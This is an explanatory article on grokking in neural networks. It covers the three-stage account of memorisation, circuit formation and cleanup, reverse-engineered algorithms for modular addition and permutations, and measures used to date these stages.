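# Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup: three stages of learning in overparameterised neural networks

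## Fitting the data, learning the rule, and the delay between them

Some neural networks fit their training data perfectly, keep failing on new data for a long time, and then begin to succeed on it. Researchers call this late success grokking, and some divide the training of these networks into three stages. In their account, the network stores its training examples during memorisation, builds a circuit that computes a general rule during circuit formation, and loses the stored examples during cleanup. Its score on new data stays poor until cleanup, when it jumps. The account bears on the older question in machine learning of how a network with far more parameters than training examples learns anything beyond those examples.

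### Training, loss and weight decay

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's error on the training set, a set of examples with known answers. Researchers keep back other examples as a test set (many papers call it a validation set), which they do not use to adjust the weights. A network generalises if it gives the right answers on examples outside the training set. It has memorised the training examples if it gets them right only by storing them, which does not help it with unseen examples.

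Error has two common measures, and grokking is hard to follow without keeping them apart. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's answer is right. Loss also takes account of how confident the network is. For every possible answer the network computes a raw score, called a logit, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right answer:

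loss = −log( exp(z_right) / Σ exp(z_k) )

where z_k is the logit of answer k and the sum runs over all possible answers. Training minimises the average of this over the training set.

Suppose there are three possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 2 while the others have 0. The right answer then has a probability of 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. Doubling every logit lowers the loss to 0.036, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0007. The prediction is the same each time, so accuracy does not change. The loss never reaches zero with finite logits, so training keeps changing the weights after the network has stopped making mistakes.

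In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of continued training on linear predictors, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They proved that when such a predictor can classify the training data without error, its weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Meanwhile, the proportions between the weights, which determine the predictions, drift towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. This drift is far slower than the fall in the loss, so the predictor can still be changing usefully when the training loss is already tiny.

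*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that, in networks without weight decay, the updates after perfect training accuracy go largely into scaling up the logits. Rounding limits this scaling. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The paper showed that once the right answer's logit is far enough ahead of the others, the loss rounds to exactly zero and learning can stop altogether.

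Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, so that large weights survive only if they reduce the loss. One common way to write it uses the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give the total that training minimises as

total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

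where α sets the strength of the decay. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy, but they usually require larger weights, which raise the other term, and training settles where the two effects balance. It follows that two ways of producing the same answers on the training set need not be equally good under this total. The one that reaches a given logit with less parameter norm has the lower total loss, even though training accuracy is perfect with either.

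### Many solutions for the same data

An overparameterised network has enough weights to fit its training data in many different ways, including by memorising it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomly relabelled the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. This left no relation between image and label for a network to learn. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on which regularisation methods were used.

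Zhang and colleagues did not have to retune the training for random labels, and it took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images as they prepared them, this is about 102,000 weights, roughly a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network had.

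Many different solutions can fit the same training data, which is easiest to see in the linear case. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and so does any consistent linear system with more unknowns than independent equations. One can even build a bad solution deliberately by fitting a network to the training images with their true labels and the test images with random labels. The resulting network is perfect on the training set but useless on the test set. Soudry and colleagues say that most solutions that minimise the training loss in overparameterised models will not generalise well, which means that the training procedure must somehow be selecting among them.

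Researchers still disagree about which solutions training favours. Zhang and colleagues noted that for linear models, gradient descent (the standard method of small downhill steps) starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. But they warned against relying too heavily on this, because a change in preprocessing on a dataset of handwritten digits raised the norm from about 220 to 390 yet halved the test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise the same concern more generally. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual solution, whether measured by norm or description length, to success on new data. By contrast, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that long-standing theory can explain much of this behaviour, and uses simple linear models to reproduce good generalisation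 after a perfect fit.

The random-label experiment compares two networks at the end of training, each trained on a different set of labels. It shows that networks can easily memorise their training data outright, but not whether a network that ends up generalising memorised first. To find out, we need a single training run in which both memorising and generalising solutions appear.

### Modular addition and the discovery of grokking

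Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 5 = 1 modulo 12. Experiments on networks generally use a larger clock, with 97 or 113 numbers, starting from 0.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call the task the canonical problem for studying how networks learn in a simple setting. It is convenient mainly because every case can be listed. With 97 numbers there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, so researchers can train on part of the table and test on all the rest. Test accuracy is therefore exact, whereas for photographs it is estimated from a sample. The rule is also known in advance, so researchers have something definite to look for inside the trained network. And because the network receives each number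 as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no order, it starts with no knowledge of arithmetic.

The delay described below depends on how the numbers are presented to the network, so it is not a property of modular addition as such. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-symbol-per-number inputs with compact random binary codes of 14 digits, the data became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the mathematician and computer scientist Mikhail Belkin called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks that networks now perform.

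Grokking was discovered by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, a member of an OpenAI team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. The network had long since fitted its training data, but with the extra training it became accurate on unseen sums. The team named the effect after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) then reported the effect on a range of small tables of this kind.

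Power and colleagues' main example was division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They used a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. They trained it on half of the table, or 4,656 equations, so there were more than 80 weights for every training example. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to come near 100%. Test loss rose between roughly 100 and 100,000 steps, as the network grew more confident in wrong answers, and then fell.

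The length of the delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For the table of permutations of five objects, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed close together and the delay largely disappeared. On some tables, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training set, even when that set held 95% of the entries.

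Power and colleagues ran the main example without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs did use weight decay, which they found more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions.

"Long after" is vague, and papers differ in what they count as grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) requires training and test accuracy to both finish at 95% or more, and test accuracy to be below 50% when training accuracy first reaches 95%. These cut-offs are conventional, and a run with 55% test accuracy at that point would not count, however long it then took to reach 95%.

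### Circuits and the three stages

Accuracy and loss measure a network's outputs, while the three-stage account describes its internal workings in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. A memorising circuit stores training examples. In addition modulo 12, for example, it would raise the logit of 1 for the particular pair 8 and 5. A generalising circuit computes the underlying rule, so it works for any pair.

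A network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit at once, because their contributions to the logits can add up. Varma and colleagues built a simplified simulation of this, in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. Both circuits favour the right answer on a training pair, but on an unseen pair the memorising circuit adds its full strength to the logit of a wrong answer. If it adds 10 to that logit while the generalising circuit adds 6 to the logit of the right answer, the network gets the pair wrong. If the memorising contribution shrinks to 4, the network gets the pair right, although the generalising circuit has not changed. Circuits in a trained network are not separate tables like these, so the example only illustrates how a working rule could be present without improving test accuracy.

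*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual account of the three stages, based on reverse-engineering a small transformer trained on modular addition. In the memorisation stage, the network fits its training set by storing it, and test performance is poor. In circuit formation, a generalising circuit grows and gradually replaces memorisation in fitting the training examples, but test performance stays poor. In cleanup, weight decay removes the memorising circuit, which adds to the parameter norm but now does little to reduce the loss. Test accuracy rises sharply at this stage, although the generalising circuit was already in place.

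This account consists of three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. The first is that memorisation comes before generalisation. The accuracy curves in the division experiment fit this well, but it is not a general law. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small model that began to generalise and only later switched to memorising. The second claim is that the generalising circuit grows before the test score moves. Testing this requires measurements inside the network, because the test score is supposed to stay flat while the circuit grows. The third is that the removal of memorisation causes the jump in test score. Showing that the two happen together is not enough, because the generalising circuit may still be strengthening at the same time and could cause the jump by itself. The division run also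 fits this claim poorly, because in this account weight decay removes the memorisation, and the run had no weight decay.

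## Reverse engineering a network and dating its stages

To test whether a generalising circuit grows before the test score improves, researchers need to know what the circuit computes. Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a network that had finished training, working out from its weights how it did modular addition. They then checked copies saved earlier in training to see when that method had appeared. Nanda and Lieberum had already published a first version of the analysis as a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda said that the effort went into understanding the finished network, and that "what happened during training just fell out".

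### The network and its training

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest. The input is three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and the model gives its answer at the equals sign.

The computation has four parts. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads copy information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on a and b. Each of 512 neurons then adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative (an operation called ReLU). A final linear step turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Going by these layer sizes, the network has roughly 226,000 weights, or nearly 60 for every training pair.

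Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single update of the weights, using all the training pairs at once. The optimiser was AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay alone shrinks every weight by 0.1% per epoch. A weight that did not help reduce the loss would therefore halve in about 700 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

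### Addition as rotation

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. The numbers 0 to 112 lie on a circle, and each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called a frequency. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo 113, because 113 steps make exactly k full turns and end where they began.

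For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. With k = 14, and leaving out complete turns, 100 is at 0.389 of a turn and 20 is at 0.478. The sum is 0.867 of a turn, which is the position of 7.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Nanda and colleagues call its method Fourier multiplication, and it has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
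2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The output weights add up the scores for c over all the frequencies, which gives the logit of c.

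The first step is only a lookup table, since the embedding has a separate list of numbers for every symbol. The last two steps are also easy for a network, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer and can serve as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, whereas an ordinary layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention can compute such products because it multiplies the information it copies by proportions that depend on the input. Two of the four heads did this, each for one frequency, and the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. The neurons then approximated further products.

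A cosine is largest at zero, so the score cos(w(a+b−c)) is highest when c is the right answer. But a single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong answers. With frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With frequency 14, an answer that is off by one scores 0.71, but an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, since eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives some wrong answers a score this close to 1.

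Adding several waves solves the problem, since different frequencies have their near misses in different places. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal strength, the right answer scores 1 on each of them, or 5 in total. An answer that is off by one scores

0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97

The highest-scoring wrong answers, those off by 16, score 2.59, so the right answer leads by at least 2.41. With a single wave, the lead is less than 0.002. A network could also widen a small lead by scaling up all its logits, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason their own small network for modular addition used several frequencies.

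A network needs only a few frequencies, even when the modulus is large. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number required grows with the logarithm of the modulus, assuming the frequencies are chosen at random and have equal strength. For a modulus of 113, their formula guarantees at least a 50% chance that four frequencies will put the right answer ahead of all others by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of 10,000, eight frequencies are enough.

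### Checking the algorithm by removing parts of it

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the size of each one. A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct frequencies, but only six were appreciably large in the trained embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55%.

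The neurons fitted less closely. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in their output. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variation in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. Replacing the network's logits with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

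A formula can describe a network's output well without capturing everything the network relies on, so the researchers ran ablations, deleting components and measuring the effect on the loss. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They also ablated the neurons, where keeping only the ten patterns that the output weights use halved the loss. Deleting those ten and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

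These results are strong evidence that the key frequencies are necessary and sufficient for the finished network's performance. The 70% improvement is tiny in absolute terms, since accuracy is 100% either way, but it rules out a useful second method in the part of the logits that the waves do not explain. The evidence is weaker for the details of how individual neurons do the multiplication, because 79 of them did not fit the formula well.

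### Four measures of progress

Nanda and colleagues could run the same ablations on any saved copy of the network, which gave them two measures to track through training. They added two simpler measures.

To find restricted loss, the researchers split the logits into waves in a and b, keep the constant term and the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms for the key frequencies, set the rest to zero, and then compute the loss. If the generalising circuit exists but something else in the network is masking its output, restricted loss will be lower than test loss.

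Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs, where memorisation can help, when only the key frequencies are removed. It relies on the assumption that a stored table of answers has no particular periodic pattern. The table's effect on the logits should therefore spread over all frequencies, and removing a few should leave it nearly intact. Under this assumption, a low excluded loss means that the network can fit its training pairs without the generalising circuit.

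The third measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value makes up nearly all of the total. Here the values are the sizes of the waves in the network's embedding or output weights, so a rising coefficient means the weights are concentrating on fewer frequencies. The fourth measure is the sum of squared weights, which is the square of the parameter norm.

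Restricted and excluded loss both need a list of key frequencies, which the researchers identified at the end of training. To avoid relying on this hindsight, they also tried deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and recording the largest resulting loss. This gave broadly similar curves.

### The three stages, epoch by epoch

**Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The Gini coefficients hardly change. The network is memorising its training pairs without needing the key frequencies, which are still useless for the task on their own.

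**Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network is coming to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss begins to fall as the key frequencies become able to do the task by themselves. The sum of squared weights declines smoothly, which is why Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay probably drives circuit formation.

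**Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss suddenly drops. The sum of squared weights falls sharply and the Gini coefficients rise steeply, so the weights are becoming smaller and more concentrated on a few frequencies. Restricted loss continues to fall and excluded loss levels off. The researchers' explanation is that weight decay is removing what is left of the memorised answers. The network is stable after about epoch 14,000.

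The best-supported claim is that the circuit grows before the test score moves. Two separate measures change direction thousands of epochs before test loss does, and each can be clearly interpreted in terms of an algorithm that the researchers had checked by ablation. The researchers also discuss a rival idea, in which the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens on one that generalises. The same run is evidence against this idea, because a random search would not show steady progress in advance.

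It is less clear that the removal of memorisation causes the jump. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where test loss starts to drop, so the circuit is improving while the memorised answers disappear. The rise in excluded loss also comes before cleanup. Taken at face value, this means that memorisation lost much of its ability to fit the training pairs during circuit formation, and that cleanup removes what is left. The boundaries between stages are turning points in a set of curves, and the researchers had no general criterion for predicting when the jump would happen.

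### How a working circuit can leave the test score low

The simulation by Varma and colleagues showed how a memorising circuit can outweigh a working generalising circuit on unseen pairs. Converting the logits to probabilities shows how much this can affect the loss.

Consider one unseen pair, with invented numbers. The generalising circuit gives the right answer a logit of 5. The memorising circuit, which has nothing stored for this pair, happens to give a wrong answer a logit of 8. The other 111 answers have 0. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of

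e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁸ + 111) ≈ 0.05

The network assigns 92% probability to a wrong answer, and its loss is 3.1. If we remove the memorising circuit's contribution, as restricted loss is meant to do, the right answer's probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56.

Suppose that later in training the right answer's logit has risen from 5 to 8 and the wrong answer's has fallen from 8 to 3. The right answer now has a probability of about 96%. If only the wrong answer's logit had fallen, the right answer would have won with 53%. If only the right answer's logit had risen, the two would have tied at 49% each, and any further rise would have put the right answer ahead. Removing memorisation and strengthening the generalising circuit can each turn a wrong answer into a right one, so we cannot tell from the date of the jump which of them was responsible.

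In a transformer that does modular addition, the same weights can serve both the memorising and the generalising circuit. Pearce and colleagues designed a simpler task in which some weights can only serve memorisation. They trained a small network on a fixed set of 1,200 sequences of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant, so weights attached to them are useful only for recognising particular training sequences.

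While this network was memorising, it had large weights on digits throughout the sequence. Most of its weights then moved smoothly towards the generalising solution, and test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights on the irrelevant digits. Training loss rose slightly before that, because shrinking the weights made the fit a little less accurate. This experiment shows cleanup more directly than the modular addition experiment does, but the task was designed to make cleanup visible, and the researchers used a form of weight decay that favours setting weights to zero.

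### Other starting points and other tasks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four other sets of random starting weights. All four networks learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four key frequencies instead of the original five. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it by at least 70%.

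The three stages appeared in all of these runs. Memorisation was always complete by around epoch 1,400, but the end of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. The random starting weights therefore seem to have little effect on how fast the network memorises, but a larger effect on how long it then takes to generalise. The researchers also found versions of the algorithm in two-layer transformers and for addition modulo 53 and 109, though whether there was a delay between memorising and generalising depended on regularisation and the amount of data.

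*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) set a harder test by changing the task. It trained networks on several group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. The main example was permutations of five objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to learn to identify. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

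The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose extends the idea of adding numbers by rotation. A matrix, which is a square table of numbers, can represent a rotation, and multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix for the combined rotation. Matrices can represent permutations in the same way. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. It then adds up the entries on the diagonal. This total is largest when the three operations cancel out, which happens when c is the right answer. For rotations, the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the score from modular addition.

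Permutations of five objects can be represented by several sets of matrices, which serve the same role as frequencies in modular addition. The main network used two of these sets. One assigns each permutation +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a four-by-four matrix. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and the researchers could define restricted and excluded loss as before.

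They again found three stages, on a much longer timescale: memorisation until epoch 2,000, circuit formation from about 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. They describe these stages as partially overlapping, and their data give at least two reasons to treat the boundaries with caution. First, the network learned the simple +1/−1 rule at around epoch 250, during memorisation. This rule is part of the generalising circuit, although it does little for the test score because it can only narrow 120 candidate answers to 60. Second, the four-by-four matrices, which perform most of the computation, appeared only at around epoch 50,000, long after the circuit formation stage began.

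In a second run with different starting weights, test loss dropped twice. It first fell as the network removed memorised answers after a working circuit had formed. It then levelled out while the network learned another set of matrices, at around epoch 100,000, before falling again. When a network learns several generalising circuits at different times, each may have its own formation stage, and a single set of three dates no longer describes the run.

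Researchers also disagree about the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues report that a later study by Stander and others reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which sorts permutations into subsets called cosets. The ablation results of Chughtai and colleagues do not depend on how one describes the mechanism. Deleting the two sets of matrices from the logits raised the loss to 7.6, and deleting the rest lowered it. Their measures may therefore still track the generalising circuit correctly, but the disagreement about what the circuit computes makes this less certain.

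### Networks that add in a different way

There is similar disagreement about modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that modest changes to the design produced a different algorithm. They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

Both methods begin by placing a and b on a circle. The Pizza method then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the sum. Its angle is half of the one required, and the neurons double it. They can do this without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values. The resulting score for an answer c is

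|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness of the method because when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Pizza network using only one of its circles got 32.8% of the answers right. The other circles make up for the failures because they place the numbers differently.

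Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the two methods apart. In a network whose attention they fixed at equal proportions, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits for each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling step by checking every possible input, which shows that the neurons double the angle but not how they do it. Pearce and colleagues derived a similar factor, the square of the same cosine, for a network that adds the two inputs and has no attention.

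The method a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied attention from fixed, equal weights to its normal form. The Pizza dominated when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. This makes sense if networks learn the method their components support, since attention supplies the products that the Clock requires.

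The Pizza method complicates dating the stages only slightly. It also uses a few key frequencies, although restricted loss would keep only the part of its output that does not depend on a − b. A larger difficulty is that many networks had no clear circles. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% test accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met the paper's criterion for circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks of two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. "The Clock and the Pizza" left the detailed analysis of these networks to later work, so it is uncertain whether measures based on key frequencies would date their stages correctly.

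McCracken and colleagues think the Clock and Pizza methods are different implementations of one algorithm. In their view, neurons in both kinds of network respond to groups of numbers that are close together on a suitably rearranged circle, and the network finds the answer by combining many such groups. They call this an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

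Zhong and colleagues found extra circles in the embedding of their Pizza network, well placed to handle the pairs that the main circles handle badly. Yet the main circles alone achieved 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones contributed little to the final predictions. They conjecture that the extra circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later shrank them. If so, this affects the meaning of cleanup, because weight decay removes redundant parts of the generalising circuit as well as memorised answers. A falling sum of squared weights would then not be enough to show that memorisation is disappearing.

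Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task. In a later review of Nanda and Lieberum's post, Nanda was proud of the research and said its main value was to prove that one can recover a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. Nanda also thought readers had taken too much interest in the specific algorithm and the explanation of grokking, and added that some details of even this small network remained unexplained. Nanda's team has since moved on from ambitious reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the team's new approach as choosing problems that matter for the safety of current models and measuring progress on tasks with testable results.

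## Whether other measures find the same stages

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers cannot use them to follow a network that is still training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, describes this reliance on hindsight as typical of progress measures. It is reasonable for studying a run that has ended, but if part of the network's rule used other frequencies early in training and the network later dropped them, restricted loss would not detect that part.

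Both measures also require a known algorithm, and neither predicts when the test score will jump. Other researchers have proposed measures that avoid one or more of these problems. Their networks differ in size, task and learning rate, so comparing step numbers across experiments is of little use. It is more useful to compare each boundary between stages with the accuracy curves from the same run.

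### Restricted loss without hindsight

For some tasks, researchers know in advance what the rule should look like in the network's output. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers, each with 48 possible values, have the same parity. On a grid of all 2,304 pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard. Lin and Wang could therefore split the output into a checkerboard part and a remainder, and compute restricted and excluded loss without first examining a fully trained network.

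The results were quite different from those for modular addition. In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only near generalisation. Either the generalising circuit forms very late on this task, or it starts to form earlier but does not yet show in the output.

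Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that something does change earlier. They took copies of the network saved during the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in timing. Later in the plateau, stronger decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it, roughly in proportion to the change. This relation was present about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, when accuracy was still at chance.

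The pulses do not show what had changed inside the network. A slow decline in the parameter norm is an unlikely explanation, since the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. The method requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but it takes a lot of compute. One example run needed 3,310 retrained branches.

### Accuracy thresholds and what they hide

The simplest way to tell when each stage starts and ends is to use accuracy alone. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sets boundaries at the steps where training accuracy first exceeds zero and first reaches 100%, and at the same two points for validation accuracy. In its modular addition example, the network memorised its training set within 300 steps and reached full validation accuracy at around step 7,000.

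Stage boundaries based on accuracy cut-offs are easy to compute but sensitive to the cut-off chosen. A network that guesses randomly among 97 answers is right about 1% of the time, so its validation accuracy can exceed zero before it has learned anything. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% accuracy in three consecutive checks, because accuracy can repeatedly cross a threshold when the learning rate is high.

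Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, also defined their stages by accuracy, but they measured what happened within each one. They divided the network into two parts. The encoder, everything before the last layer, turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The readout, the last layer, turns that representation into logits. They trained small transformers and simpler networks on modular addition, permutations of five objects, and the task of deciding whether three hidden digits out of 40 contain an odd number of minus signs.

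Their main measure is the critical dimension. To compute it, they group the representations of many inputs by the right answer and project them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low value means the encoder has separated the answers well.

The critical dimension fell gradually through all the stages. Depending on the task and the type of network, between 20% and 80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, the share was between 5% and 50%. The test examples give better evidence of early circuit formation, because memorising can itself separate training examples by their answers. At the low end of their range, almost all of the improvement came during or after the jump in test accuracy.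 Because the curve declines smoothly, it has no clear point that marks the end of memorisation or the start of cleanup.

Chou and colleagues also measured how closely the similarities between representations matched the labels, separately for training and test examples. A closer match means that updates to the readout lead more directly to the right answers. During the plateau, the match was much closer on training examples than on test examples, and the gap closed as the network generalised. In runs without grokking, the gap was much smaller. They conclude that the readout fits the training examples quickly while the encoder improves slowly.

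These measurements also cast doubt on a well-known case of grokking on images of handwritten digits. The original experiment produced the delay by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the encoder got worse before test accuracy rose. The critical dimension went up, and even a newly fitted readout lost accuracy. The delay disappeared under standard training. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a generalising circuit was growing during the plateau.

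### Dividing a prediction among weights, examples and steps

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, approach the problem from the training process. A network's final output is its initial output plus all the changes made by training, and they derived an exact way to divide up those changes:

final output = initial output − sum of example contributions − sum of weight decay contributions

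Each example contribution belongs to one weight, one training example and one step. It is how far the example pushed the weight at that step, multiplied by how sensitive the output was to the weight. Adding up the contributions for a layer shows how much the layer mattered at each point in training. The sensitivity changes during a step, so the researchers averaged it over 100 points within each step. The summed contributions then reproduced all the decisions of their transformer for addition modulo 113, compared with only 74.8% when they used ten points.

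In this run, the contributions began to grow at around step 200, as the network started memorising. At that point, the decoder, at the output end, was the most influential layer. Cyclic patterns, the first sign of the cyclic solution, appeared in the contributions around steps 450 to 500, while the network was still fitting its training set. Training accuracy became nearly perfect at around step 800. The total contributions from both examples and weight decay peaked near step 1,700. Test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939, where training stopped.

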